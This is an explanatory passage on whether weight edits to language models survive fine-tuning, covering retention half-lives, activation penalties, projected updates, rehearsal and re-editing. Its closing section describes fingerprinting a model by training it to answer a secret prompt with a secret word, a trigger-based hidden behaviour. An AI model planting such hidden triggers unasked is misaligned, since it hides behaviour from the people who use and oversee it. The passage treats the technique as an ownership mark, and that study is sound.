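AlphaEdit does far better than MEMIT in the long sequence, but MEMIT keeps more of its edits after LoRA training, so success in one test doesn't guarantee success in the other. The size of the contrast is less certain, because Liu and colleagues say they ran their sequential experiments with C set to the identity. If that includes the MEMIT runs, they lacked the method's usual protection for old keys. Unedited GPT-J scores 27% in their test, so a score of 2% means the model had lost much more than its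 edits.

Later edits and later fine-tuning also threaten an edit in different ways. ROME changes only one layer, so later ROME edits at that layer don't change the layers below it, and the earlier edit keeps exactly the same key. Fine-tuning can shift that key. AlphaEdit also makes new edits avoid the keys of earlier ones, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't do. Norm-Anchor Scaling stops the matrix from growing out of control, but fine-tuning doesn't seem to remove edits through such growth. The scaling may even make late edits a little easier to remove, because it shrinks them, and in Cheng and colleagues' small comparison the edits that survived had moved activations further.

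Research on long sequences of edits offers a useful way to measure loss. *ForgetBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests edits such as changing an invented person's age from 79 to 22. An edit's age is the number of edits made after it, and the half-life is the age at which the share of edits the model still recalls has fallen to half its initial level. The paper finds that methods often trade off long-term retention against success on rephrased questions.

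Half-life could also be measured in training steps instead of later edits. In the Windows Mobile case, Apple's probability fell from 0.992 to 0.297 in the first 94 steps. Linear interpolation gives a half-life of about 67 steps, but the true figure is probably lower because the probability fell fastest early on. Half-lives in steps would let readers compare editing methods directly, as long as the training data and learning rate were the same.

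### Penalties on change

Cheng and colleagues propose two ways to protect edits while the model trains on something else. The first penalises changes to the activations of the edited layers.

Its model is elastic weight consolidation, a standard technique for training a network on one task after another. Training minimises

L = L_task + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* its value before the new training, and λ the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ measures how much the model's old answers depend on that weight. Each weight is in effect on a spring, with stiffer springs for the weights that matter more.

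Applying this directly to edits would probably work badly, because F is small when the model is nearly certain. Other things being equal, an answer's contribution to F is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its probability. That product is 0.008 for an edit target at 0.992 and 0.242 for a pretrained fact at 0.41. The formula would therefore protect the pretrained fact about 30 times as strongly as the edit, even though the edit needs the protection.

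A penalty on activations avoids this problem. It could take the form

L = L_task + λ Σⱼ ‖uⱼ − vⱼ∗‖²

where uⱼ is what the edited layer currently returns for edit j, and vⱼ∗ is what it returned just after editing. In the earlier example of gradual drift, the output moved from (0, 2) to (0.24, 1.28) at the first stage, which gives a penalty of 0.58 (before multiplying by λ), and to (0.36, 0.32) at the third, which gives 2.95. The penalty thus responds at the first stage, well before the edit fails a test. It also covers both a change in the matrix and a shift in the key, since either one changes the output.

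The activation penalty doesn't cover the layers above the edit, which can change how the model turns the same value into a word. This gap is serious because Cheng and colleagues found that edits are lost even when only the unedited layers are trained. A penalty on the model's final answer to each edited prompt would close the gap. However, both penalties require a list of the edits, which people who download and fine-tune a published model rarely have.

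### Projecting training away from the edit

The second proposal reverses AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit removes the part of an edit that would act on old keys, and this method would remove the part of each training update that acts on edited keys. If the columns of K are the edited keys and are linearly independent, the projection is

P = I − K(KᵀK)⁻¹Kᵀ

The projection P turns a training change D into DP. Since PK = 0, where K contains the edited keys, (W' + DP)K = W'K, so the edited matrix still returns the stored value for every edited key after training. With LoRA, the change is BA, so replacing A with AP is enough. With AdamW, the projection must come after the optimiser rescales the gradient, because rescaling can put back what the projection removed.

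This protects the matrix but not the keys, so a large enough shift in a key can remove an edit even if the matrix hasn't changed.

Projecting the updates in every layer would solve this. If training can't change the first layer's output for the edited prompt, the second layer receives the same input as before, and so on through the last layer. As long as the embeddings and other small parameters stay frozen, the model's answer to that exact prompt can't change.

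The method can protect only a limited number of edits, because each protected key can use up a direction in which training could otherwise change the matrix. A key in GPT-2 XL's MLP output matrices has 6,400 numbers, so protecting 100 edited keys in one matrix uses up at most 1.6% of the directions. Protecting whole prompts in every layer takes one direction per token, and many of the model's other matrices have inputs of only 1,600 numbers, so about 160 prompts of ten tokens each could use up all their directions. P would then be zero, and training couldn't change those matrices at all. The method therefore seems practical for a few important corrections, but not for thousands.

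### Rehearsal

The simplest protection is to mix the edited statements into the fine-tuning data, a method known in continual learning as rehearsal. The model then trains on the edits and the new data together instead of one after the other. An edit that still has a probability of 0.99 produces almost no gradient, but the gradient becomes strong if the edit weakens, so rehearsal automatically concentrates on the edits that need it.

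How much training rehearsal adds depends on the number of edits and how often each one has to reappear. Suppose rehearsal adds 1% to the 170,000 commonsense questions in Cheng and colleagues' training, or 1,700 examples. With 100 edits, each one appears 17 times per pass, about once every 156 steps. That may not be often enough, since the Windows Mobile edit lost most of its probability within 94 steps, though at a different batch size. With 10,000 edits, repeating each one even this often would take 170,000 extra examples and double the training.

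Rehearsal would also make it harder to tell whether the original edit lasted, because the model could answer correctly after relearning the fact from the fine-tuning data. This doesn't matter to a developer who only wants correct answers, but a researcher would need a control model that trained on the same rehearsal data without being edited first.

### Editing after fine-tuning

A developer can avoid losing edits to fine-tuning by making them afterward. Cheng and colleagues warn that editing again after every adaptation step may be burdensome, but the computation itself often takes little time. At ROME's two seconds per edit in GPT-2 XL, rewriting 1,000 facts in each of 20 fine-tuned models would take about 11 hours on one graphics card. Testing which edits survived fine-tuning could reduce this time, since only the failed ones need replacing.

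The preparation may take more work. MEMIT and AlphaEdit use statistics about the model's keys, which fine-tuning changes, and MEND and MALMEN may need a newly trained editor. Someone also has to keep the list of edits, get access to every derived model and check each one afterwards.

Saving the weight change from the original edit and adding it to the fine-tuned model wouldn't avoid this. If the edit changed the matrix W by U and fine-tuning changed it by D, the sum is W + U + D in either order. Editing last helps because the method recalculates the edit from the keys and values that the fine-tuned model produces. The same applies when one base model has many LoRA adapters. An edit to the base reaches all of them, but each adapter can still override it.

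Editing last may also let the model learn more from fine-tuning. In most of Cheng and colleagues' comparisons, models that had been edited first learned less from fine-tuning than unedited ones. But a later edit could damage the new skills, since statistics from Wikipedia text may not protect them. Neither main study includes models that were fine-tuned and then edited, so the size of that damage is unknown. Researchers could measure it by adding such a version to Cheng and colleagues' four versions of each model.

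### Edits as fingerprints

Weight edits can also mark a model as its owner's property. The owner trains the model to answer a secret prompt with a secret word, then later uses that prompt to check whether someone else's model is a fine-tuned copy. This fingerprint has to survive fine-tuning, but that is easier to achieve than for a factual correction.

The owner of a fingerprinted model needs only a few of the marks to remain. If each mark survived at the rate of ROME's edits in Llama 3 8B, 37.4%, and losses were independent, there would be a 99% chance of at least one of ten marks surviving, although a single training run could well remove many at once. At the same rate, someone who had corrected ten facts would lose about six of the corrections. A made-up fingerprint prompt also has no strong original answer to compete with, unlike the facts in Wen and Zhang's tests. A high detection rate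 for fingerprints would therefore be poor evidence of how long ordinary factual edits last.
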